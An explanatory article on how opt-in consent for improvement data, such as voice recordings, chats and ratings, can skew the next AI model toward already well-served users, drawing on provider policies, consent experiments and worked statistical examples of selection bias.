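# How opt-in data collection can skew the next model toward already well-served users

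## What is opt-in data collection, and how does it shape the next model?

Opt-in data collection means using people's data only after they have agreed to it. Companies that make voice assistants, chatbots and similar products apply it to improvement data, meaning the recordings, conversations, corrections and ratings from people's use of a product that engineers use to train or test the next version. The usual alternative is opt-out, where the company uses the data unless the user objects. A third approach, active choice, has no default and requires the user to answer yes or no before they can finish setting up the product.

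People mostly debate opt-in data collection as a privacy issue, but it also determines whose data trains the next model. The users who agree are not a random sample. If they speak, write or judge differently from those who refuse, the training data will not represent users as a whole. A company could therefore respect every user's choice and still build a model that works best for those who opted in.

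### From the phone to the next release

Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* uses an example to explain why people listen to recordings. Someone asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, "What's the weather in Austin?" and gets the forecast for Boston. By default, the device only checks for a wake word such as "Alexa". Once it detects one, it streams the audio to Amazon's servers, where a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and other software acts on the text.

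Engineers measure such mistakes by word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words the person actually spoke:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The recogniser got one of the five words in "What's the weather in Austin" wrong, so the word error rate (WER) for this request is 1/5, or 20%. Calculating it requires a correct transcript to compare against. The recogniser's own output can't serve as one, so somebody has to listen to the recording and transcribe it.

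Whether anybody can listen depends on the consent setting. In Google Assistant, according to Google's *Manage audio recordings in your Web & App Activity*, that setting is off until the user turns it on. While it is off, Google still processes the sound in order to answer, but it does not save the recording to the user's account, and a reviewer has nothing to correct. (Refusal is not quite total. Google also improves its recognisers by routes that this setting does not control, among them federated learning, in which the training happens on users' own devices and the recordings stay there.)

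If the user has agreed, the recording joins a large pool from which the company draws a small sample. Apple's reviewers heard less than 0.2% of requests to its assistant Siri before the company suspended the work in 2019, according to Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019). Li's *Google resumes human review of Assistant audio, requires opt-in for 'recordings'* puts the figure for Google at 0.2% of audio snippets. A reviewer listens to each sampled recording, transcribes what the person said and annotates it. The recording and the corrected transcript together form one training example.

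Retraining then adjusts the recogniser to minimise its mean error across all these examples. In the simplest version, every example counts equally, so a way of speaking that supplies a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the weight. Everyone receives the new version, so people who refused to share their data get a recogniser fitted to other people's voices. Withdrawing consent later does little to undo past training. Amazon, for example, reserves the right to keep using systems trained on data it has since deleted.

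### Where products stand now

Opt-in audio collection came out of a scandal over people listening to voice assistant recordings. In spring 2019, as VentureBeat recounts, Bloomberg reported that contractors around the world were listening to Alexa recordings, and Amazon confirmed it. In July a contractor leaked Google Assistant recordings of users in the Netherlands, and people were also found to be reviewing Siri recordings. Apple apologised on 28 August. It stopped keeping audio by default and invited users to opt in, but said it would keep using computer-generated transcripts, which contain the recogniser's own mistakes. Google also made audio storage opt-in, and when it resumed human review the following year, it switched the setting off until users had looked at the new terms, as Li reports. Amazon instead let users opt out of human review.

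Siri users who opt in today agree to fairly broad data collection. Under *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, Apple may store all of a user's interactions with Siri and Dictation, including audio, for up to two years, and may use transcripts to fine-tune its speech recognition models. Apple employees may listen to a subset, which the company may keep for longer. The choice a user makes when setting up an iPhone also applies to other Apple devices and supported accessories set up with that phone, so one person's consent can cover a speaker that a whole family talks to.

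Opt-out is the norm for typed conversations. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the policies of six large American developers and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that some offered no way to opt out. Their wording is cautious because the policies often lacked essential information. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, moved from opt-in to opt-out in September 2025, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared five services in February 2026, including the Chinese DeepSeek and xAI's Grok, and found that all five trained on consumer chats by default.

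The providers' current terms bear this out, with some differences in wording:

- For personal ChatGPT accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, sharing is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.
- Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, chats with Gemini can train Google's models while a setting called Keep activity is on.
- Microsoft uses both text and voice from its consumer chatbot Copilot unless the user opts out or belongs to an excluded category.
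- In Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company writes of users who "choose to allow" the use of their chats. That sounds like opt-in or active choice, but Wheeler classes the arrangement as opt-out, because the policy permits training unless the user disables the setting.

Chatbots often have separate data rules for audio. By default, Google does not use Gemini audio to improve its services, and OpenAI trains on dictated audio only if a consumer has chosen to share it. Mistral, a French company, may train its models on voice messages from its consumer plans unless the user opts out (*Do you use my voice messages to train your models?*). The same person can therefore share text but withhold speech, so a developer's written and spoken data can come from rather different groups of people.

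Users who have opted out of training may still hand over an entire conversation by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. X applies the same rule to Grok. Google collects the feedback together with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploads. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, add that prompts asking which of two answers is better work in a similar way, and they call the practice deceptive. Christakis wants providers to make an opt-out "feedback-proof". Collecting data this way changes the sample by bringing back some people who opted out, but only those who rate answers, and only with the conversations around a rating. Developers can also train on the judgement itself, as preference data.

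### Consent is one filter among several

Many people never see a consent screen. About half of American adults report having used an AI tool, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center study cited in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026); the other half have no chats to contribute. Data from smartphone apps can similarly under-represent older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones (Suresh and Guttag, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, 2019).

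Among people who opt in, those who make more requests are also more likely to be heard. Suppose reviewers pick 0.2% of requests at random, and two people have agreed to share theirs. One makes 1,000 requests a year and the other makes 100. The chance that a reviewer hears at least one of the first person's requests in a year is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. For the second person, it is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%.

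After users consent and give feedback, the developer decides whose data to keep. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft leave business accounts out of training by default, which removes much professional use. Google may delete audio early if it no longer needs it, and says it may need less audio for some languages over time. Microsoft does not train Copilot on data from users under 18, people who are not signed in, or anyone in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. It also tells users that more diverse conversations help its models serve "important regional languages". By that reasoning, the country exclusions could make its models serve some of those languages less well, and a user in Lagos who wants to share data cannot.

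The effects of these filters multiply. In the invented numbers below, people who agree make as many requests as those in the same group who refuse.

| | Group A | Group B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Requests per week | 16,000 | 2,000 | 11.1% |
| Left under opt-in (30% of A and 20% of B agree) | 4,800 | 400 | 7.7% |
| Left under opt-out (10% of A and 15% of B object) | 14,400 | 1,700 | 10.6% |

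In this example, light use reduces group B's share of the data more than consent does. Opt-out also filters by consent, but more weakly, because few people in either group object. If the company can transcribe only 300 recordings a week, the size of the pool hardly matters. A random draw would give group B about 33 transcripts with no consent filter, 32 under opt-out and 23 under opt-in. Different numbers would change these results. For example, a group that the product serves badly might click thumbs-down more often and regain some of its share.

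### Naming the skew

*Selection bias* is a systematic difference between the people in the data and the people the model is meant to serve, as when a speech recogniser for a whole country trains only on recordings of smartphone owners. Suresh and Guttag describe it as a difference between the training distribution, P̂, and the true distribution, P. Training minimises the model's expected loss, such as a penalty for transcription errors, over P̂ rather than P. *Consent bias* is the part of selection bias that arises because people who consent differ from those who do not. In the invented example, it accounts for the fall in group B's share from 11.1% to 7.7%.

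A model trained on data with no selection bias would still work better for some people than for others. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group that is 5% of the population is only 5% of a perfectly proportional sample, and the model will probably still be less reliable for that group. So a performance gap alone is not evidence of consent bias.

A user's *propensity* is the probability that their data enter the training set. If the person with 100 requests a year had a 20% chance of agreeing to data collection, and an 18% chance of having their data included once they agreed, their propensity would be 0.20 × 0.18, or roughly 4%.

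Statisticians call data *missing at random* if, after accounting for what the developer knows about users, consent is unrelated to what the missing data would have shown. For example, older users might agree less often, but among people of the same age, those who refuse are no harder to understand than those who consent. The name is a little misleading, since consent here does depend on age. A developer who knows users' ages can correct for this by giving each older volunteer more weight. Data are *missing not at random* if consent is still related to the missing data after that accounting, as when, among people of the same age, those the assistant keeps mishearing are the ones who refuse. Giving older volunteers more weight then can't make them representative of older people who refused.

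Whether a developer can correct for skew in opt-in data depends partly on what it knows about the people who opted in, and privacy protections limit that. Apple attaches Siri recordings to a random identifier that changes several times an hour and is not linked to the user's account. Its examples of the information that accompanies a recording are the category of request, device specifications, performance statistics and approximate location. These examples do not include age or first language, so a correction that depends on either may not be possible in practice.

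An *under-served group* is one for which the current model makes more errors than for others, and the *performance gap* is the difference in error rate between that group and the best-served one. If the WER is 20% for the under-served group and 10% for the best-served one, the gap is 10 percentage points. A proper test of whether the consent filter widens this gap compares two versions of the next model, one trained on data from users who agreed and the other on an equally large random sample of all users' data. If the gap is 8 points in the first version and 6 in the second, the consent filter has made it 2 points wider than it would be with random sampling, even though both versions improve on the old gap of 10.

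## Who agrees to share data, and who refuses?

Consent bias is hard to measure because researchers usually have no data on people who refuse to share it, and so can't compare them with those who agree. One way around this is to ask for consent from people whose details an institution already holds.

### Most of the missing never said no

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, emailed 4,000 University of Michigan students to ask whether they would let the university use their data for learning analytics. This term covers software that uses students' records to, for example, warn an adviser that a student is falling behind. Students answered by clicking a link, but the question was hypothetical and no data was shared. Half the students saw opt-in wording and half saw opt-out wording. The researchers emailed equal numbers of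 men and women and oversampled minorities, so that Black students, about 4% of the student body, made up 17% of the sample. They could look up every student's gender and ethnicity in the university's records, including those of students who ignored the email.

Nearly everyone had. Only 272 students, or 6.8%, clicked an answer, and 197 of those agreed.

| | Emailed | Answered | Agreed, among those who answered | Agreed, among everyone emailed |
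|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,000 | 166 (8.3%) | 116 (70%) | 5.8% |
| Men | 2,000 | 106 (5.3%) | 81 (76%) | 4.1% |
| White | 1,108 | 98 (8.8%) | 71 (72%) | 6.4% |
| Asian | 1,104 | 72 (6.5%) | 57 (79%) | 5.2% |
| Hispanic | 1,104 | 74 (6.7%) | 52 (70%) | 4.7% |
| Black | 684 | 28 (4.1%) | 17 (61%) | 2.5% |

White students were more than twice as likely as Black students to answer, and women were more likely to answer than men. Response rates differed significantly by ethnicity (p = 0.002) and gender (p = 0.0003). Among the students who answered, Li and colleagues found no significant difference in consent between groups, but this is weak evidence that the groups consent at equal rates. Only 28 Black students answered, so their true consent rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

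The effect of not replying depends on the default. Under opt-in, it counts as a no, so on these numbers the university would have data from 6.4% of White students and 2.5% of Black students. One of the researchers, writing in Inside Higher Ed, called the result "clear consent bias", which it would be under opt-in. Under opt-out, not replying counts as a yes. Just 2.4% of the White students and 1.6% of the Black students refused, so the university would keep data from about 98% of both groups. The University of Michigan School of Information, in *Women, Black students may opt out of sharing learning data* (2021), blurred the difference between refusing and not replying. Black students in the study were less likely than White students to refuse and more likely not to reply.

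The wording of the email may have mattered too. Of the students who answered, 78% agreed under the opt-in wording and 67% under the opt-out wording. Li and colleagues treat this difference as noise, reporting a p-value of 0.39, but their counts give about 0.04. Confusion could explain some of the difference, since "yes" in the opt-out email meant "yes, I would opt out". The researchers found two mistaken clicks among students who continued to a follow-up survey, and there may have been more among those who didn't.

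That survey, which 119 students finished, suggests why people agree. Each extra point of trust in the university, on a seven-point scale, multiplied the odds of consent by 2.3. Each extra point of comfort with instructors using the data multiplied them by 3.1, while each extra point of concern about data collection cut them by 78%. Women tended to score higher than men on all three, and on the fitted coefficients these effects nearly cancelled out. Black students trusted the university less, by about two-thirds of a point. This could explain their silence, but the estimate comes from only ten Black students (p = 0.10), all of whom had trusted the researchers enough to fill in a survey.

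### Why "nothing to hide" can fail

The Michigan team knew the gender and ethnicity of people who refused, but had not collected the data those people were refusing to share. Lin (2020), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, obtained both by collecting the data first and asking permission afterwards. Members of an online survey panel filled in what looked like ordinary market research about smartwatches, including questions about their income, age, ethnicity and children. On the next screen, a fictitious smartwatch manufacturer asked them to share their answers, one item at a time. The back button no longer worked, so nobody could change an answer before sharing it. Lin could then compare what the 2,583 usable participants shared with what they had told her. Some answers are missing because people could choose "prefer not to say" in the first stage.

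Lin wanted to separate two motives for refusing. An *intrinsic* preference is a desire to keep something private regardless of how it would be used. An *instrumental* preference comes from what a person expects to lose if a company learns the information. For instance, a reckless driver might refuse an insurer's tracking device because it would raise their premium.

If people had only instrumental motives, careful drivers would accept an insurer's tracking device to get a discount, and the insurer could assume that anyone who declined was a bad risk. This is the reasoning behind "if you've got nothing to hide, you've got nothing to fear". It fails if people also differ in their taste for privacy. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2020), a set of slides on the same project, gives the example of safer drivers who particularly dislike sharing their location.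 In that case, the people who decline might be good drivers.

Lin works out when this happens. Write *c* for a person's intrinsic cost of sharing and *t* for what they expect to lose if the company learns about them. They refuse when *c* + *t* is larger than whatever the company offers in return. Let σc and σt be the standard deviations of the two across people, and ρ the correlation between them. Refusers tend to be the people with the most to lose, as "nothing to hide" predicts, if and only if

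ρ + σt / σc > 0

The condition depends only on the sign of the covariance between the total *c* + *t* and the instrumental part *t*. That covariance is ρσcσt + σt², and dividing it by σcσt, which is positive, gives the expression above.

Suppose intrinsic costs have a standard deviation of $2 and expected losses have one of $1, so the ratio is 0.5. If the correlation is −0.3, the ratio and the correlation add up to 0.2, and refusers have more to lose on average than sharers. If the correlation is −0.7, the sum is −0.2, and refusers have less to lose. When expected losses vary more than intrinsic costs, the ratio is above 1, so refusers have more to lose whatever the correlation. This condition doesn't depend on the average size of either motive, so it implies that a general rise in distrust would reduce how many people share without changing which way the sample leans.

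The instrumental motive for withholding improvement data is probably weak, since a recording of somebody asking for the weather rarely changes the prices they pay. If so, the skew depends mostly on whether a taste for privacy itself is correlated with traits that matter to the model, such as an accent or a way of phrasing requests. There is no general reason to expect that it is or isn't.

Lin's experiment separated the motives by varying the reward. For some participants, each item they shared added one percentage point to their chance of winning a gift card. For others, the reward rose if their answers showed a high income or a plan to buy a digital device soon, and fell if they didn't. Among participants who had to opt in and were offered the flat reward, sharing depended heavily on the item. When the company offered nothing, 50% shared their gender, 36% their income and 29% whether they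 had children. An average offer worth 33 cents per item raised those figures to 70%, 56% and 53%.

People keen to buy were over-represented in the shared data when they stood to gain, which roughly fits the "nothing to hide" explanation, though the result was borderline (p = 0.065). Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, a later version of the paper, argues that income worked differently because wealthier people's stronger taste for privacy about their income kept them out of the data even when sharing would have benefited them. But the average income in the shared data did not differ significantly from the average among all participants, with or without the extra incentive. The skew appears in simulations from a model that Lin fitted to people's choices, in which a company relying on shared data always overestimated its proportion of low-income customers.

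Willingness to share can also vary with the type of data. Lin estimates that, across all the items, the people who valued privacy most tended to be male, non-white and less wealthy. Wealthier people, however, were more reluctant to share their income. The same customer could therefore be over-represented in one kind of data and under-represented in another.

### Paying a few people well, or marking the refusers

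The published version of *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2022) puts the average intrinsic value people place on keeping an item of personal data private between $0.14, for gender, and $2.37, for information about children. These averages are a misleading guide to what a company would have to pay for a representative sample, which must include reluctant people too. According to the paper's 2020 draft, persuading 97.5% of people to share their purchase plans would cost $5.08 per person, and a full demographic profile would cost $29.72.

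Lin simulates a smartwatch maker that uses customer data to set prices. With only the data people share for free, the company earns $1.44 less per customer than it would with everybody's data, a loss of about 3% of profit. The average customer withholds 5.31 items, so if the company bought data from everyone, it would break even at 27 cents an item, which is less than the average person wants for seven of the nine items. Lin therefore looks at what happens if the company asks fewer people and pays them more.

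But about $0.88 of the $1.44 comes from fitting the pricing model to incomplete data, and each customer's data helps fit the model for all the others. If a random 1% of customers were enough to fit it, the company could spend $88 on each of them, or $16.65 an item, more than three times what even the purchase plans would cost. The remaining $0.56 comes from not knowing the individual customer, which no sample can reduce.

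The arithmetic also applies fairly well to a speech recogniser or a chatbot, where data is collected to fit a model that everyone uses. Its weakness is the assumption that 1% is enough. Lin concedes that the calculation may be simplistic, and that the percentage should rise when customers vary more or the model is more complex. This matters a lot for a small group, because a random 1% of 100,000 customers is 1,000 people, and a group that makes up 2% of customers would contribute about 20 of them.

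Lin's other remedy costs nothing and uses data the company already has. For each item of data, the company adds a marker to the model that records whether the customer withheld it, so the model can learn how refusers differ from sharers on average. In the simulation, the average price was $199.05 with complete data. When customers withheld data, it was $179.22 without the markers and $194.26 with them, so the markers removed about three-quarters of the bias.

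The markers helped much less with decisions about individuals. The profit lost for every 1,000 customers fell only from $2,441 to $2,384, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and for people who had shared everything the loss rose slightly. A marker separates refusers from sharers, but it doesn't capture the differences among refusers. Lin adds that the method works only if the company still observes the outcome it cares about, such as sales, for customers who refuse. A seller usually can, but a company training a speech recogniser has no transcripts from people who refused to share recordings, so it would have no data to attach the marker to.

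### Agreeing can change what people do

The data discussed so far are facts about people, which stay the same whether or not anyone asks for them. Conversations and ratings, however, may depend on whether the people producing them know the data will be used to train an AI system.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing, so people who reject a stingy offer give up money to punish it. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI for future players. In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether people could opt into the training and whether they could read about how their data would be used. Most opted in, and most skipped the reading. Those who opted in without reading played much like people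 who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers.

A second experiment compared brief and detailed disclosures and found similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that information about training changes the data only when people engage with it. Alternatively, people who care about fairness may be more likely to read notices. Because participants chose whether to read, comparing readers with non-readers can't fully separate the two explanations. An earlier study by the same team gives some support to a real change in behaviour. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) reports that participants kept up their altered play even when it was no longer needed. Kool cautioned there that the motive was unclear, and that people may have been following a natural tendency to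 reject unfair offers.

Two users who both consent can supply different kinds of data, and a developer can't detect this from the consent rate. If people in some groups are more likely to read the consent request, those groups' judgements will also be more deliberate.

### Chatbot users say yes when the cause is good

The experiment closest to an actual chatbot comes from Switzerland. For *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming referendums, using the Swiss open-source model Apertus. After at least two exchanges, it asked people to donate their anonymised conversation to help train the model. They randomly assigned participants to one of four consent screens. One had only a plain description and a yes-or-no choice. The others added a label with icons explaining where the model came from and how it handled data,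 a dashboard for setting limits on use, or both.

The four versions of the screen made no detectable difference to how many people agreed. Of 205 participants, 188 (91.7%) agreed, and the rate ranged only from 90.0% to 93.3% across versions. Because so few people refused, a better screen had little room to raise the rate.

Age and education both predicted whether people donated their data. The odds of donating roughly halved with each step up in age group and rose by about 50% with each step up in education. However, only 17 people refused, so a few different decisions could change these estimates considerably. The participants were also not representative of the country. About half came through LinkedIn, universities and personal contacts, and nearly half held a degree. Another 79 people started the study but did not finish it. If all of them had refused, the donation rate would have been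 66%.

The donation was also simulated. Participants didn't know this when they decided, but they knew they were helping a non-commercial project with a civic purpose, and refusing may have felt a little rude. The dashboard gives a better idea of what a company could expect. Two-thirds of those who saw it (67.6%) restricted use to academic research, so a commercial developer could not have trained on their conversations.

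Evidence about commercial chatbots is much thinner. Since they mostly train on chats by default, the interesting people are the ones who go into the settings and turn training off. Surveys from 2026 measured what users know and feel, which is some way short of that:

- In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) of American adults, 58% were uncomfortable with how AI companies use their conversations for training. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the answer.
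- In the same survey, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that companies train on chats, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*.
- Profound's *Platform choice, privacy and task allocation in the consumer AI assistant market*, another company survey, found that knowing an assistant's training policy predicted protective behaviour better than being worried did.

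Together, these suggest that the people who opt out are those who know about training policies, rather than those who object most to them. If that knowledge rises with education, for example, opting out would remove well-educated users and leave in people who might have objected had they known. This remains a guess, because none of the three breaks down users' actual settings by age, income or language. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2026) does at least support the general idea. In its field experiment on online data sharing, the effort of making a choice mattered more than users' preferences.

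### The skew has no fixed direction

Medical researchers encountered consent bias before AI developers did, because studies of patients' records may require each patient's permission. Lin cites 2005 work on the bias that results from requiring everyone's explicit consent. Li and colleagues list older studies in which consent to take part in research varied with age, gender, socioeconomic status and ethnicity, and conclude that minorities are less likely to consent in many settings.

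The newer results partly match the earlier ones. Black students at Michigan were less likely to answer, and non-white participants in Lin's experiment valued their privacy more highly. The results for education are less consistent. In Switzerland, better-educated people donated data more readily, but in an experiment with Facebook users, younger, poorer and less educated people asked for less money for their data. A product that pays for data might therefore over-represent the people whom an appeal to civic duty would miss.

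Either skew could help or harm an under-served group, depending on who is in it. If a chatbot answers older people's questions poorly, the Swiss pattern would deprive its developer of the conversations most needed to improve it. If a speech recogniser works poorly for speakers with less schooling, offering money might make them a larger share of contributors than of users. None of these experiments compared well-served users with badly served ones, so they don't show whether frustrated users withhold their data or share it in the hope of a better product.

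The samples limit how far these findings generalize. Michigan's students are young, attend a selective university and come disproportionately from well-off families. Their 72% consent rate covers only those who answered the request, and 93% never did. Lin's participants belonged to a panel that answers surveys, so, as she points out, her estimates of how much people value privacy are probably too low. Only 14% of her sample had household incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 29% in the census figures. The Swiss participants had volunteered for a study about AI and voting. Neither Lin's sample nor the Swiss one includes people who ignore every request, and at Michigan those people were the main source of the skew.

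Willingness to share also depends on the kind of data. A 369-person study presented in April 2026, *A decade later*, found low willingness to share data with educational software, particularly for emotion detection and gaze tracking. *Data sharing in learning analytics* (2025) concludes that consent to share educational data depends on context, and that people may think about privacy differently in education than in health care. Consent rates for grades or medical records are therefore a poor guide to consent rates for voice recordings made at home.

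A company can start measuring its own skew by logging, for each group it can identify, how many users saw the request, how many answered and how many agreed. These counts would at least distinguish users who refused from those who never answered. Finding out whether refusers' data differ is harder, and Lin suggests two ways to do it. The company can pay a randomly chosen group enough that practically all of them share, and compare their data with what ordinary volunteers provide. Or it can compare the volunteers with outside statistics such as a census, which works for age or income but not for something no census records, like how often a voice assistant misrecognizes their speech.

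## When does a group's absence from the data make the model worse for that group?

One of the Michigan researchers, writing in Inside Higher Ed, expected educational support tools to become less accurate for students similar to those who withhold their data. This could happen for several reasons. The developer may have too few examples of a group for the model to learn from. The model may be unable to suit two groups at once, in which case training favours the larger one. Or the people in a group who consent may differ from those who refuse, so that even a large sample misrepresents the group. Collecting more data reliably fixes only the first of these problems.

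### Too few examples

Suppose groups A and B make up fractions πA and πB of a product's users, and fractions cA and cB of them consent. If everyone who consents supplies the same amount of data, then

B's share of the data = πB·cB / (πA·cA + πB·cB)

When both groups consent at the same rate, group B's share of the data equals its share of users. The skew depends only on the ratio of the two consent rates, so rates of 60% and 20% skew the data as much as rates of 30% and 10%.

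In an invented example, a voice assistant has 1,000,000 users, 80% in group A and 20% in group B. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B consent, and each person who consents contributes one recording, the company gets 240,000 recordings from A and 20,000 from B. Group B then makes up 20% of users but 7.7% of the data.

To turn recordings into errors, suppose that a group with *n* recordings gets a word error rate, in percentage points, of

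WER = 5 + 1000/√*n*

The 5 stands for errors that no amount of data would remove, such as those caused by mumbling or a passing lorry. The remaining error shrinks as recordings accumulate, but halving it takes four times as many recordings.

| | Recordings from A | Recordings from B | A's WER | B's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in (30% of A, 10% of B) | 240,000 | 20,000 | 7.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
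| Random sample of the same total size | 208,000 | 52,000 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Equal consent (30% of both) | 240,000 | 60,000 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Opt-in, with four times as many users | 960,000 | 80,000 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 2.5 |

The consent filter widens the gap by 2.8 points compared with a random sample of the same size. B's smaller size accounts for the other 2.2 points. Refusals also raise WER more for a small group than for a large one. B has 40,000 fewer recordings than it would under equal consent, and its WER is 3 points higher. If 40,000 of A's volunteers withdrew instead, A's WER would rise by only 0.2 points.

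With four times as many users, the gap halves even though B's share of the data is still 7.7%. But extra recordings narrow the gap only if some of them come from B. Suppose a redesigned consent screen raises A's consent rate from 30% to 40% and leaves B's unchanged. The company gets 80,000 more recordings, B's share falls to 5.9%, and B's WER under this formula is still 12.1.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, found that real consent requests can make the skew worse or reduce it. They asked 5,028 Facebook users what they would accept for their data, varied how they asked, and then calculated whose data a company would get. A request designed to maximise volume could make the skew worse by drawing in more of the people who were already most willing to share. Once most of those people had joined, any further volume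 had to come from everyone else, which reduced the skew. This second effect tended to outweigh the first when a large percentage of people were sharing.

### One model for everyone

Developers usually train a single model to minimise its average error, which is called average-loss training. This can hurt a small group no matter how many recordings the group supplies.

Imagine a model with one adjustable setting, θ. The best value is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and each group's error is the squared distance from its best value. If B supplies a fraction *s* of the data, the mean error is

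(1 − *s*)θ² + *s*(1 − θ)²

This is lowest at θ = *s*, so B's error is (1 − *s*)² and A's is *s*². If B's share of the data falls from 20% to 7.7%, its error rises from 0.64 to 0.85 and A's drops from 0.04 to 0.006. The errors don't depend on the number of recordings, so adding a million more in the same proportions would not change them.

Consent bias doesn't always matter here, even when the compromise is bad for B. Suppose a certain sound means "pen" when people in A say it and "pin" when people in B do, and the recogniser can't tell the groups apart. It makes the fewest mistakes by always writing "pen", whether B supplies 7.7% of the data or 20%, so equal consent rates would not help B.

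A recogniser wouldn't have to compromise between A and B if it could identify a speaker's accent from the first few words and interpret the same sound differently for different people. The problem therefore depends partly on the model's size and design. Developers can also give B's examples more weight, though this makes the model somewhat worse for A.

### When volunteers are unlike refusers

Both calculations assumed that the people in B who consent speak like everyone else in B. If they don't, a formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 gives the size of the resulting error.

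Say a company wants to know the average of some quantity *Y* over *N* users, such as the WER that each of them gets, but only *n* of them have consented. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, write Meng's identity as

average among those in the data − average among everyone = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of *Y* across all users, which measures how much they differ. The square root measures how scarce the data is. The correlation between a person's value of *Y* and whether that person is in the data is ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation.

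The formula can be derived exactly. Let *R* be 1 for people in the data and 0 for the rest, and let *f* = *n*/*N* be the consent rate. The average of *Y* among people in the data differs from the overall average by the covariance of *Y* and *R*, divided by *f*. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so the covariance is ρσ√(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula, ρσ√((1 − *f*)/*f*).

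In this form, the error depends on the consent rate rather than the number of people. In a random sample of a large population, ρ is almost always tiny, which is why a random sample of a thousand people can describe a country. Collecting data by consent doesn't ensure that ρ will be small.

In the invented example, 20,000 of B's 200,000 users consent, so the square root is √(180,000/20,000) = 3. Suppose the standard deviation of WER among B's users is 10 points, and users with higher WERs are slightly less willing to share, with a correlation of −0.05. The average WER among B's volunteers is then 0.05 × 3 × 10 = 1.5 points lower than the whole group's. A random sample of 44 users would typically be off by about as much. With ten times as many users and the same consent rate, the error would still be 1.5 points.

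Bradley and colleagues could measure such an error because American health authorities counted how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, a figure that three surveys also estimated. By May 2021 the Delphi-Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, was overestimating uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 per round, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points, and its margin of error had included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

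Bradley and colleagues calculate that Delphi-Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses in April 2021 estimated vaccination no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. With roughly 255 million American adults, the square root in Meng's identity is about 32, so a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering the survey is enough to produce a 17-point error.

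Part of the reason was that some groups were less likely to answer. Delphi-Facebook under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and it did not correct for education or race. Household Pulse corrected for both, but its estimate was still off by 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues conclude that missing groups can't account for all the discrepancies. People who answered probably also differed from people of the same age, race and education who didn't, which would make the data missing not at random.

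*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated the official vaccination rate by more than one with 2,700 did. A reply to Bradley and colleagues, *Big data, big problems* (2021), accepts that big surveys don't solve every problem but objects to judging them by the data defect correlation. Surveys also have errors that don't come from who answers, and a survey that gets the level wrong may still be useful for following a trend.

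Meng's identity has a further limitation that matters more for AI. It is about averages, and a model can learn correctly from a sample whose averages are wrong. If people with a strong accent often refuse to share their data but some consent, a flexible speech recogniser can still learn from them how the accent maps onto words. It fails when a way of speaking hardly appears in the data at all. Ratings are more vulnerable, because two people can type the same question and want different answers. If the people who refuse prefer shorter answers, the volunteers' data would not show it.

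### Test sets made up of volunteers

A test set can't avoid the problem this way, because its purpose is to measure an average. Suppose B's true WER is 12.1 and the company tests the model on one fresh recording from each of B's 20,000 volunteers. With the correlation above, the company would measure 10.6, which is 1.5 points too low, yet the usual formula would give a margin of error of only about 0.14 points.

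The measured gap can shrink too. If the correlation and standard deviation are the same in group A, its 30% consent rate makes the square root 1.5 instead of 3, so A's WER looks only 0.8 points better than it is. The gap would appear to be 4.3 points instead of 5.0, only because fewer people in B consented. If badly served users were more willing to share, the test would exaggerate the gap.

Pooling the groups hides more of the error. In the example, the average WER is 8.0 when each group is weighted by its share of users, but 7.4 when weighted by its share of people who consented, even if the volunteers in each group are perfectly typical of that group.

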